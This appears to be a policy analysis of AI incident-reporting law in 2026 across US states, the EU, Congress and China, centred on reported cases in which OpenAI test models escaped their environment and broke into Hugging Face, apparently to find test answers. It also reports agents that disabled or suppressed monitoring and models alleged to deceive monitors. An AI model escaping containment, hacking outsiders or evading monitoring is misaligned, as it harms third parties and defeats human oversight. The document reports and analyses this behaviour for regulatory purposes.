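The state laws cover a company once it starts training a model meant to exceed 10^26 operations. It is less clear when the model itself becomes a frontier model, because SB 53's text, as reproduced by AGORA, defines one as a model that "was trained using" more than that many operations.

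Suppose a company has used 6 × 10^25 of a planned 2 × 10^26 training operations when the partly trained model causes an incident. The company is already a frontier developer, but it could argue that the model isn't yet a frontier model, so the company has nothing to report. The state could answer that the definition of a developer includes anyone who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, which suggests that a model can qualify before its training ends.

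Giving outside evaluators access to a model doesn't count as deployment in any of the three states. Illinois extends this exception to outsiders researching the model, according to the Illinois General Assembly's text.

Legislators clearly had unreleased models in mind when they wrote the incident rules, because all three states' reporting forms must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use. But everything the states receive about a particular unreleased model is confidential. The published framework describes the company's general approach and doesn't have to name any model.

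This gap would matter more if AI systems did most AI research. A company could then use each unreleased model to build the next, while its public documents described a much older one.

### The AI Act's exemption for research and testing

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development on AI models before a developer places them on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. A recital adds that the duties should not apply to a model that a company uses purely for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights.

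Researchers try out many models that never reach a customer, and documenting each one for a regulator would take time without protecting many people. The exemption is sensible for that reason, but only if a model can't do much harm to outsiders while its developer is still testing it.

The contrary view is that developers of the most capable models have to manage risk throughout development. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the matter said the summer's break-ins could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

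The Act gives some support to this view. A developer may have to notify the Commission before it has finished training a model, which would be odd if the Act did not apply until release. Another recital calls for measures to reduce systemic risk throughout the model's lifecycle. The Code of Practice also commits its signatories to assessing risk continuously, with lighter tests at chosen points during development and a full assessment before release.

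A defender of the exemption can reply that all of this concerns models intended for the market. A developer planning an October release may have to start work on the model's risks in June, but a model the company will never sell has no release to prepare for. The reply seems strong for a pure research prototype. It is weaker for a model the company intends to sell, because an accident in training may show that the developer was not managing the risks properly.

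Adopting the contrary view would also burden few researchers, because the risk duties apply only to models with systemic risk, which few companies develop. A university laboratory that trains small models would have no new duties.

The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act uses that phrase for planned trials of an AI system outside a laboratory, so it is a poor fit for a test that accidentally ends inside another company's servers.

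### What happened at OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had deliberately reduced their safeguards to measure their maximum capability. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find answers to the test. California later alleged in a complaint against OpenAI that the intrusion involved about 700 AI agents and lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

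Some people at OpenAI had seen warning signs much earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives these dates:

- In late May, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission.
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, the company opened a security incident. It made repairs and resumed testing, but the leaders in charge didn't grasp the significance of what the agents had been doing.
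- Over the weekend of 11 and 12 July, the models were inside Hugging Face's systems.
- On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity on its own network.
- On 20 July, it connected that activity to Hugging Face.
- On 21 July, it told Hugging Face and the public.

By then, Hugging Face had found and stopped the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that someone had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company had reported the attack to law enforcement. Hugging Face could tell that AI agents were responsible but not whose they were. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI identified the agents as its own five days later.

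ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI was unaware of the breach until Hugging Face published its post. OpenAI says its own security team discovered the breach. The two accounts may differ on what prompted the discovery, but in both, Hugging Face knew about the attack several days before OpenAI did.

OpenAI then disclosed the details in stages. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it said the second model was an internal prototype it had never intended to release. It also said that its models had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and that it would notify the services' owners. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that neither company had given the exact date of the attack. OpenAI published a dated timeline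 on 26 August, five weeks after its first announcement. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published a separate investigation of the models' behaviour the same day.

OpenAI's findings also bear on whether disclosure duties should begin at release. The company used instructions, filters and monitoring with its released models that it did not use in these tests. When it later repeated the test with ChatGPT's instructions and software, it found that they could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. On this evidence, a model can be considerably more dangerous inside the company than after release, yet most of the public documents describe it only after release.

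### The other companies' disclosures

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had also entered outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Meta disclosed a similar incident within days of OpenAI's announcement. Merken and Scarcella (2026) count three affected companies in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed four incidents. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), it judged that its models had pursued their tasks recklessly but found no attempt at concealment.

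The AI safety laws did not require these disclosures. OpenAI's announcement may have made it easier for the other companies to come forward, and it made silence riskier for them. A company that discovered the first such incident at a time of less public attention might not have disclosed it.

### Incident definitions and deadlines

| Law or code | Reportable event | Deadline | Who receives the report |
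|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | same definition | 72 hours | DIGIT |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | same definition | 72 hours | emergency agency and Attorney General |
| All three states | critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | an appropriate authority, such as the police |
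| EU Code of Practice | serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | death | 10 days | AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days | AI Office |

California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. The reporting period can start sooner in New York and Illinois. Under New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026), it starts when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company in New York therefore can't extend its deadline by investigating until it is certain.

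The state reports need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a brief description. OpenAI's published account was much more detailed than any of the three states would have required. Members of the public can also report an incident, so Hugging Face could have written to California's emergency office itself. However, the office only has to review reports from developers.

The reports are exempt from public-records requests in all three states. The public will see only anonymised totals, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. These totals will probably be low while the definition stays this narrow.

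The 24-hour rule is also limited to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. If a developer lost control of a model inside a hospital's network and nobody had yet been hurt, the event might endanger patients without qualifying as one. These laws would then not require the developer to notify anyone within a day.

### The breach under California's four clauses

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. An event is a critical safety incident under the law if it fits any one of four clauses.

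The first clause covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, if this results in death or bodily injury. Nobody has reported an injury from the breach, so the clause doesn't apply, and it wouldn't apply to most thefts either. If a foreign government stole the weights of OpenAI's best model, the company would have to report it under this clause only if somebody was hurt or killed as a result. Under the European Code, signatories have five days to report such a theft.

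The second clause covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The models' actions fit the law's description of catastrophic risk rather well, since the models carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the harm was far below the law's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. SB 53 counts intangible property, so stolen data could contribute to the total, but Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed only five customer datasets.

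The third clause covers loss of control of a frontier model, again only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI had clearly lost control of its models. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* shows that legislators added the death or injury requirement to this clause and the first one in late amendments. Without that requirement, OpenAI would probably have had to report the breach.

The fourth clause doesn't require any injury. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

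The state would have had its best case under this clause. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability and did not ask the models to subvert OpenAI's own controls, so the exception for tests probably doesn't apply. OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world, which supports the claim that it increased risk. Deception would be harder to show, because a model that gets past a technical barrier hasn't necessarily deceived anyone, and the four kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI identified, such as cheating on tasks and communicating without permission, don't include lying to its staff. California's conclusion therefore seems defensible, though it depends on a narrow reading of "deceptive techniques". Anthropic's incidents would be even harder to fit under this clause if its models didn't try to conceal what they were doing.

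A later discovery comes closer. OpenAI reported in early October that agents in use inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Suppressing an alert is more like deception than breaking through a barrier is, and these agents were doing real work rather than being tested. The state would still have to show that catastrophic risk had materially increased. The public has no right to see any report OpenAI may have sent California about the discovery.

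The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adopted the same four clauses, as did Illinois, so a similar breach in 2027 would probably not be reportable in those states either. The first version of New York's act had a clause on failures of technical controls that might have covered it. Under the European Code, by contrast, a break-in at another company appears to count as a serious cybersecurity breach, which signatories must report, but the research exemption may exclude the model that caused it.

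Other American laws don't reliably fill the gap. Merken and Scarcella explain that companies listed on a stock exchange must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors. All 50 states also require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information. A developer that sees alarming behaviour in a test may not have to make either disclosure if the behaviour doesn't affect investors, consumers or personal records.

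### Whether faster deadlines would have helped

Even if the breach had been reportable everywhere, the deadlines would have made little difference. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July. If the deadlines ran from that day, its reports would have been due on 23 July in New York and Illinois, 25 July under the European Code and 4 August in California. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, before any of these dates.

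The earlier delay, of about seven weeks between the first signs in late May and the break-in, mattered more. But nothing OpenAI's staff saw in May would have been reportable under any of these rules, because no outsider had been harmed. A law requiring reports of near misses might have led someone at OpenAI to assess those signs properly and pass them on. It would also produce many more reports, most of them about trivial events, and the state would need staff who could recognise the serious ones.

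A deadline that runs from discovery also gives companies little reason to look for incidents. OpenAI believes the monitoring it has since adopted would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. A developer with no monitoring might never discover the incident and so never have to report it, unless it had promised in its own framework to monitor such tests.

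### OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had lobbied against, becoming the first major developer to do so, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports. It wanted three changes:

- SB 53 should apply to frontier models during training and evaluation.
- Developers should have to monitor those models for potential serious incidents.
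- Developers should protect against models getting round internal security controls at every stage of development.

The second change would address the weakness in deadlines that run from discovery. The offer is significant because SB 53 currently lets each developer decide how closely to monitor its own tests.

OpenAI's definition of a serious incident is narrower. It would cover conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The break-in at Hugging Face would qualify, and a failed attempt might too, since the definition only requires that the conduct could do this.

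But the definition would leave out much of what happened in 2026. It would not cover the signs in late May or the agents that disabled monitoring, because both involved OpenAI's own systems. It would also not cover a model that shut down a hospital's computers without reading any confidential data. The definition seems to fit the incident OpenAI had already disclosed better than the ones it might have to disclose next. California could widen coverage by deleting the requirement of death or injury from the third clause, which would make every loss of control reportable. That might be too broad, because companies could reasonably disagree about when a model that ignores an instruction is out of control.

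Legislators would have to make either change themselves, because the Department of Technology's yearly review doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident. Scott Wiener told Mission Local in September that Newsom should have signed the stricter SB 1047 instead. In November, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that California still needs, among other things, to make sure that government receives enough information on serious incidents.

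### More than 80 incidents, 27 of them public

California's Attorney General sued OpenAI under older laws on 16 November, accusing it of unfair competition and public nuisance. The lawsuit contains the best evidence so far of how much voluntary disclosure can leave out. According to the complaint, as reported by Xinhua, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, compared with the 27 it had publicly disclosed.

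The complaint is one side's account, and many of the undisclosed incidents may have been minor. In July, OpenAI said it had found no other activity as severe or as large in scale as the breach of Hugging Face. But the public can't judge how serious the incidents were without knowing what happened, and the state learned how many there were through an investigation, not through SB 53's reporting system.

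Bonta also alleges that OpenAI developed models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", which is close to the wording of SB 53's fourth clause. If the state proves the allegation, OpenAI may find it harder to argue in future that its models' misbehaviour involves no deception.

The suit seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single violation. A court might count violations differently, for instance by the number of misleading statements. The more serious threats to OpenAI are the requests that a judge order it to surrender any profits from the alleged violations and to change how it tests models.

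OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published. He has a fair point about incentives, because OpenAI published far more about its incident than any law required, and the state is now using some of those disclosures against it. Other developers may conclude that publishing less is safer, which is an argument for making disclosure compulsory for all of them.

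### The European Commission's inquiries

The AI Office asked developers about security in August. By mid-October it had also sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the break-ins, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Both companies had already volunteered documents, which the office judged insufficient.

Henna Virkkunen described the office's first requests in a speech to the AI Act's scientific panel on 9 October. She said they had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, and that the security questions included whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. She spoke about the requests again in Dublin five days later but didn't name the companies.

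On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. According to Stanciuc's account of the report, the Commission had asked for more detail on the breaches and asked whether they had affected any EU-based organisations. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies".

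The research exemption probably doesn't let the companies refuse to answer. Both sell general-purpose models in Europe, and the AI Office can fine a provider for incomplete or misleading replies. The exemption matters more if the Commission tries to penalise them for the break-ins themselves. Lawyers questioned in October whether the Act covers the break-ins, because they happened during tests.

The Commission's case may depend on which models took part. OpenAI has a good argument that the exemption covers its internal prototype, which drove most of the attack and was never going to reach the market. The argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents exposed some of Hugging Face's private data. If OpenAI had already released Sol in Europe when it ran the test, it was not testing that model before placing it on the market, and the exemption's wording would not obviously apply.

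## United States federal law and the bills before Congress

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act or SB 53. In September 2026, Merken and Scarcella found no federal law aimed specifically at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and no general duty to tell the public about dangerous model behaviour that has not yet harmed anyone. Developers must also follow general investor and consumer protection laws, which have led to the disclosure of some information that no AI law requires. Members of Congress have proposed much broader duties, but none had become law by early December.

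### What investors and consumers can already learn

Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, which may be some time after they discover it. The disclosure must cover the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the company's finances.

The Securities and Exchange Commission's rule on disclosing cybersecurity incidents is a poor fit for break-ins by AI models because it defines an incident by the danger to the reporting company's own systems or data. If a listed developer's model broke into a hospital's network, the hospital's data would be at risk but the developer's might not be, so the developer might have nothing to report. Privately held developers don't have to make these disclosures.

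Under consumer-protection law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies for unfair or deceptive practices. Merken and Scarcella explain that this could cover a developer that hid known security weaknesses or made inaccurate claims about its safeguards. The law doesn't require developers to publish safety claims, but it gives them a reason to be careful about any they do publish. The deterrent is limited, because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement unless the company has broken an earlier order or a specific FTC rule.

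A company that wants to sell shares to the public must also publish a document describing its business, finances and main risks. Investors can sue if the document contains a false statement or leaves out something material.

Securities filings can reveal how an AI developer uses its own models. In its October 2026 filing, Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). The filing also reports that code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line.

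Outsiders rarely see figures like these on internal use. They don't show that Anthropic's research went 45 times faster, because a model can write a lot of code that adds little. But they are public, and a company that misleads investors can face claims far larger than SB 53's maximum fine.

Securities law is still an unreliable way to obtain safety information, because a company preparing to sell shares has much more reason to publish figures that make its engineers look productive than to describe a worrying test result that won't affect its revenue.

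### Two bills for the FTC to enforce

Four senators announced an AI transparency bill on 24 September 2026, according to *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026). The sponsors are Democrats Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republicans Katie Britt and James Lankford. The bill would have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies.

In an earlier letter, published by the Office of Sen. Katie Britt, the same four senators called system cards and similar documents the closest thing AI models have to nutrition labels. They also wanted companies to keep monitoring their models and to publish new developments that affect security and user safety.

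Nutrition labels are useful largely because every manufacturer has to measure the same things in the same units. AI developers choose their own safety tests, so readers can be unable to compare two models even when both system cards are long and truthful. An FTC rule requiring developers to report some common tests would probably help customers more than one that only required longer documents.

A House bill would give the FTC a similar role and cover more of the information that developers withhold. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8094, would direct the agency to write rules on disclosing training data and algorithms. Its lead sponsors are Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Mike Lawler. The FTC would decide which information developers must give the agency and which they must make public, according to the Office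 of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026). This information would include a summary of training data, how the developer trains the model, and whether the developer collects data from users.

Legisletter's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) reports that the bill covers models with more than 10 million monthly users and gives the FTC a year to write the rules. ConductAtlas, a company that writes about AI compliance, says the number of users is one of three alternative thresholds. It adds that the bill exempts fully open-source models, lets developers meet the requirements with system cards, and relies on the FTC's existing powers instead of creating new penalties.

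PolicyRisk's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) also lists model size and computing power among the disclosures. None of the state laws requires a developer to publish either figure. If the FTC put both on the public list, outsiders could check which developers exceed the state laws' computing threshold. The bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on 26 March 2026 and was still there in the latest records from LegiScan and other trackers.

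### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is the most detailed federal proposal. The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four other members of the House, two from each party. They had published a longer draft, the Great American AI Act, in June.

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) uses the same computing threshold as the state laws, 10^26 operations, but a different test of developer size. It defines a large frontier developer as one that, over the previous 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. A very large one had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion.

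The federal bill would cover some companies that the state laws do not. For example, a laboratory that had sold $60 million of services over three years but spent $1.2 billion on development would be large under the federal bill but far too small for the heavier state duties. A laboratory that sold almost nothing would still escape them, however much it spent.

The federal test could also exempt companies that state laws now cover. A developer with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $700 million on AI development over three years would count as a large developer under California's SB 53 but not under the FRONTIER Act. If federal law replaced SB 53, this company would no longer have to publish a safety framework.

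The bill lets the government raise these thresholds but not lower them. That seems a mistake, because Congress would have to pass another law to cover dangerous models trained with less computation.

### What developers would disclose under the FRONTIER Act

Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, and every frontier developer would have to publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. Confidential information would go mainly to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

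| | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum contents of a framework | list of topics | list of topics plus federal regulations |
| Yearly outside audit | no | yes, for large developers |
| Full text of redacted documents | developer keeps it | developer also sends it to the Under Secretary |
| Loss of control of a model | reportable if it causes death or injury | reportable in every case |
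| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Misleading statements | ban covers any statement about catastrophic risk | ban covers only transparency reports |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation for each day |

The change to incident reporting is especially important because the break-in at Hugging Face, which California officials concluded fell below SB 53's threshold, would almost certainly count as a loss of control under the federal bill. The unauthorized internet use by agents that OpenAI's staff saw in late May might have counted too. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", so the Under Secretary would need to explain when a model's failure to follow instructions becomes an incident.

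Incident reports would be confidential. State attorneys general could opt in to receive them, and from 2028 Congress and the president would get a yearly report with anonymised totals. Large developers would also send the Under Secretary summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

The daily fines remove the uncertainty over how to count a continuing violation in California. But the maximum fine for 60 days is $60 million, which is less than two hours of revenue for a company that earns $300 billion a year.

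### Independent verification and emergency orders

The bill's yearly audit is almost identical to Illinois's, but federal minimum requirements would make the audit harder to pass with a framework as weak as that of the hypothetical Fennimore AI.

Very large developers would also be checked by an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Under Secretary. Its assessors would judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate. The model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, a standard that SB 53 and the Illinois audit lack. The assessors would see unredacted records and, at least every six months, report to the government and the developer at the same time. Their work would cover models that the company uses only internally.

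Assessors would need a great deal of judgement to weigh expected benefits against a small chance of a catastrophe, so two of them could reach different answers. One might credit a model with speeding up medicine by several years, and another might treat that as speculation. The standard would still give outsiders the power to disagree with the company, which an Illinois auditor doesn't have. The government would not release assessment reports under the Freedom of Information Act.

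The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, likes this arrangement because it uses the industry's specialists and limits the Commerce Department to licensing them and intervening in emergencies. The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order up to 90 days, with renewals if the Secretary made a new finding. The fine for breaking an order would be up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

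The bill would also make the government disclose more. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote in an August blueprint that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". Under the bill, the Secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions, and send every order to Congress within three days. No federal official could use any other means to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

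The Under Secretary would need a capable office to do all this. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the bill for creating the position in a single line of its definitions. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules on frameworks, verification organisations, and which changes to a model or framework are significant. The European AI Office's experience suggests that a regulator can gain broad legal powers long before it has enough staff to use them.

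The bill went to two House committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which records no vote.

### Bills on dangerous behaviour, testing and precautions

Merken and Scarcella describe another bill that would require developers to report dangerous behaviour, such as a model's attempts to evade human oversight. The sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". Its main advantage is that companies would have to report such behaviour even if no one had been hurt.

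Its usefulness would depend on how legislators define dangerous behaviour. Developers run tests designed to elicit escape attempts or deception, and a single test may produce hundreds of attempts. If developers had to report every attempt, officials could easily overlook the serious ones. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this problem by excluding deception in tests designed to elicit it.

Senators have also considered a "duty of care", under which companies would have to show they had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm. One proposal would let the Secretary of Commerce demand evidence of those steps. The duty would fill a gap in disclosure laws, because a company couldn't satisfy it just by following a framework it had written itself.

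Another approach is for the government to test the models itself. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 proposal for a testing programme at the Department of Energy, with some tests classified. The programme would test models trained with more than 10^26 operations for risks including loss of control and "scheming behavior". This would give the government its own evidence, though very few people would see the classified results.

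Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework on catastrophic AI risks in October 2026. On the same day, a House Democrat published draft legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers. Lawsuits can also reveal information, because a court can make a company hand over internal documents, but usually only after the harm has happened.

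### A proposal to disclose how AI builds AI

None of these bills focuses on how much AI contributes to building the next model. In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a disclosure requirement on this subject. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that it would give the federal government a closer look at AI's role in development. The group published the proposal while a task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers. The proposal is not a bill and has no legal force.

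Anthropic's securities filing shows that a company can publish some of this information without obvious damage to its business. Making the figures comparable is harder. If one developer counts every line of code its model drafted and another counts only the lines engineers accepted without changes, they might report 90% and 60% while working in exactly the same way.

A regulator would want to know more than the share of code written by AI. If AI agents choose the experiments, run them and interpret the results, human researchers may have fewer chances to notice a mistake. Developers could report how much of this work people still review. It would probably be enough to publish a headline figure and keep the details confidential, since disclosing exact methods might help competitors.

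### The executive order on state AI laws

Federal policymakers have disagreed as much about whether the federal government or the states should make these rules as about what the rules should contain. Federal law can displace state law, which lawyers call preemption. In 2025 Congress considered a 10-year ban on state AI laws but dropped it.

President Trump signed an executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", in December 2025. According to CSIS, the order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. It also instructed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.

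A president can't cancel a state law by executive order. Displacing one takes an act of Congress or action by an agency using power that Congress has given it. The Federal Communications Commission regulates communications such as telephone and broadcasting, and it is far from clear that its powers cover how a company trains and tests an AI model. Any disclosure standard it adopted would probably have faced a lawsuit.

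The instruction had not led to a general disclosure duty by mid-September 2026, when Merken and Scarcella surveyed federal law. The order also did not stop New York or Illinois from completing their frontier-safety laws in 2026.

In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress adopt a light national framework that would preempt existing and future state AI laws. In June, after Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities, the president signed another order, which set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to models before release. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also has testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Officials may learn a good deal from these arrangements, but a developer can decline to take part and nobody has to publish the results.

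### From the June draft to narrower preemption

The Great American AI Act draft would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would have displaced the frontier-safety laws and AB 2013, California's training-data law. Critics quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* complained that it would replace minimum state standards with a federal maximum, while some in the industry objected to its audits and data-sharing requirements. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but thought it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping preemption.

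The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower. According to Trahan's office, it would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. In its summary, the office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of statute the preemption is aimed at. States could still enforce laws that apply to businesses generally, laws that protect children, and laws that regulate how people use AI.

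AB 2013 would probably survive preemption, because it concerns training data rather than catastrophic risk. California could also continue a case like its lawsuit against OpenAI, which relies on general unfair competition and public nuisance laws. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes AI auditing, praised the narrower preemption and called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far.

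The bill wouldn't require large developers to publish frameworks until a year after it became law. If preemption started immediately, they might have no state or federal duty to publish one during that year. Congress could prevent this gap by keeping each state requirement in force until its federal replacement begins.

### One national rule or state laws in the meantime

The best argument for a national rule is that the risks are national. If a model helps someone build a weapon in Texas, it makes little difference that the developer filed its safety framework in California. The federal government also has classified information about weapons and foreign hackers that state officials lack, and it can compare incidents from every developer. Under a national rule, a developer that operates nationwide would have one regulator to notify in an emergency.

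Companies and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors usually put more weight on the problems caused by a patchwork of state laws. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, says that a uniform standard would prevent a patchwork, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* reports that the industry has asked for a single federal guideline. For frontier safety, this argument is weaker than it sounds, because one framework can satisfy all three states. It would be stronger if other states passed conflicting rules, and Michigan and Massachusetts are considering bills.

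The first argument for keeping state laws is that Congress has debated preemption since 2025 without passing a disclosure law. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported in late September that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections concerned electricity costs. Preempting state laws before a replacement exists would remove the only binding American duties to publish safety frameworks and report dangerous incidents.

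CSIS argues that state laws are useful experiments that should inform a federal one. The FRONTIER Act supports this view, since its framework comes largely from California, its 72-hour deadline matches New York's, and its audit comes from Illinois. OpenAI made a similar case in its June blueprint for a federal framework, which Khan (2026) describes as codifying recent and pending state laws.

Supporters of state laws disagree about what should happen once Congress acts. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports and other groups asked Senate leaders in a September letter to make federal standards a minimum that states could exceed. That would let a state respond quickly to a new danger, but it would also give up much of the simplicity that companies want in return for accepting stricter rules.

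A reasonable compromise would be to preempt a state duty only when an equivalent or stronger federal one is in force. Under this test, the FRONTIER Act could replace state incident reporting, which is narrower and carries lower fines. Replacing SB 53's ban on misleading statements would be harder to justify, because the federal ban covers only one kind of document. It would also be harder to justify replacing SB 53's framework requirement for companies that are large only under California's definition.

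Any bill before the current Congress that hasn't become law by 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*), which may help proposals for stricter oversight. President Trump could still veto them, so a federal disclosure law will probably need support from both parties.

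## China, South Korea and voluntary international reporting

Congress hasn't passed a disclosure law for frontier models, but some other governments already have reporting rules. Since August 2023, China has required developers to report to the government on their training data and safety tests before they launch most public AI services. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report to a ministry on how they manage risk. The public sees very little of this information in either country. The G7 countries have also set up a voluntary scheme in which developers answer a common list of questions and anyone can read the answers.

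### What developers file in China

China's main rules for chatbots and image generators are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. Developers must assess the safety of any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, and file the results with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* traces this duty to Article 17. In practice, it applies to nearly every chatbot open to the public.

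In China, a company has to file a model if it built the model, fine-tuned it or runs its own copy, according to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?* The company goes through a simpler registration if its app only calls a model that somebody else has filed. A filing normally includes a safety assessment report, the rules for people who label data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.

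In February 2024, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, known as TC260, published a technical document on how to carry out the assessment. The translation in Emerging Technology Observatory's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* tells developers to submit the assessment report when they file. The document set numerical pass marks:

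| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| People read training data | 4,000 items | at least 96% acceptable |
| Software screens training data | 10% of all items | at least 98% acceptable |
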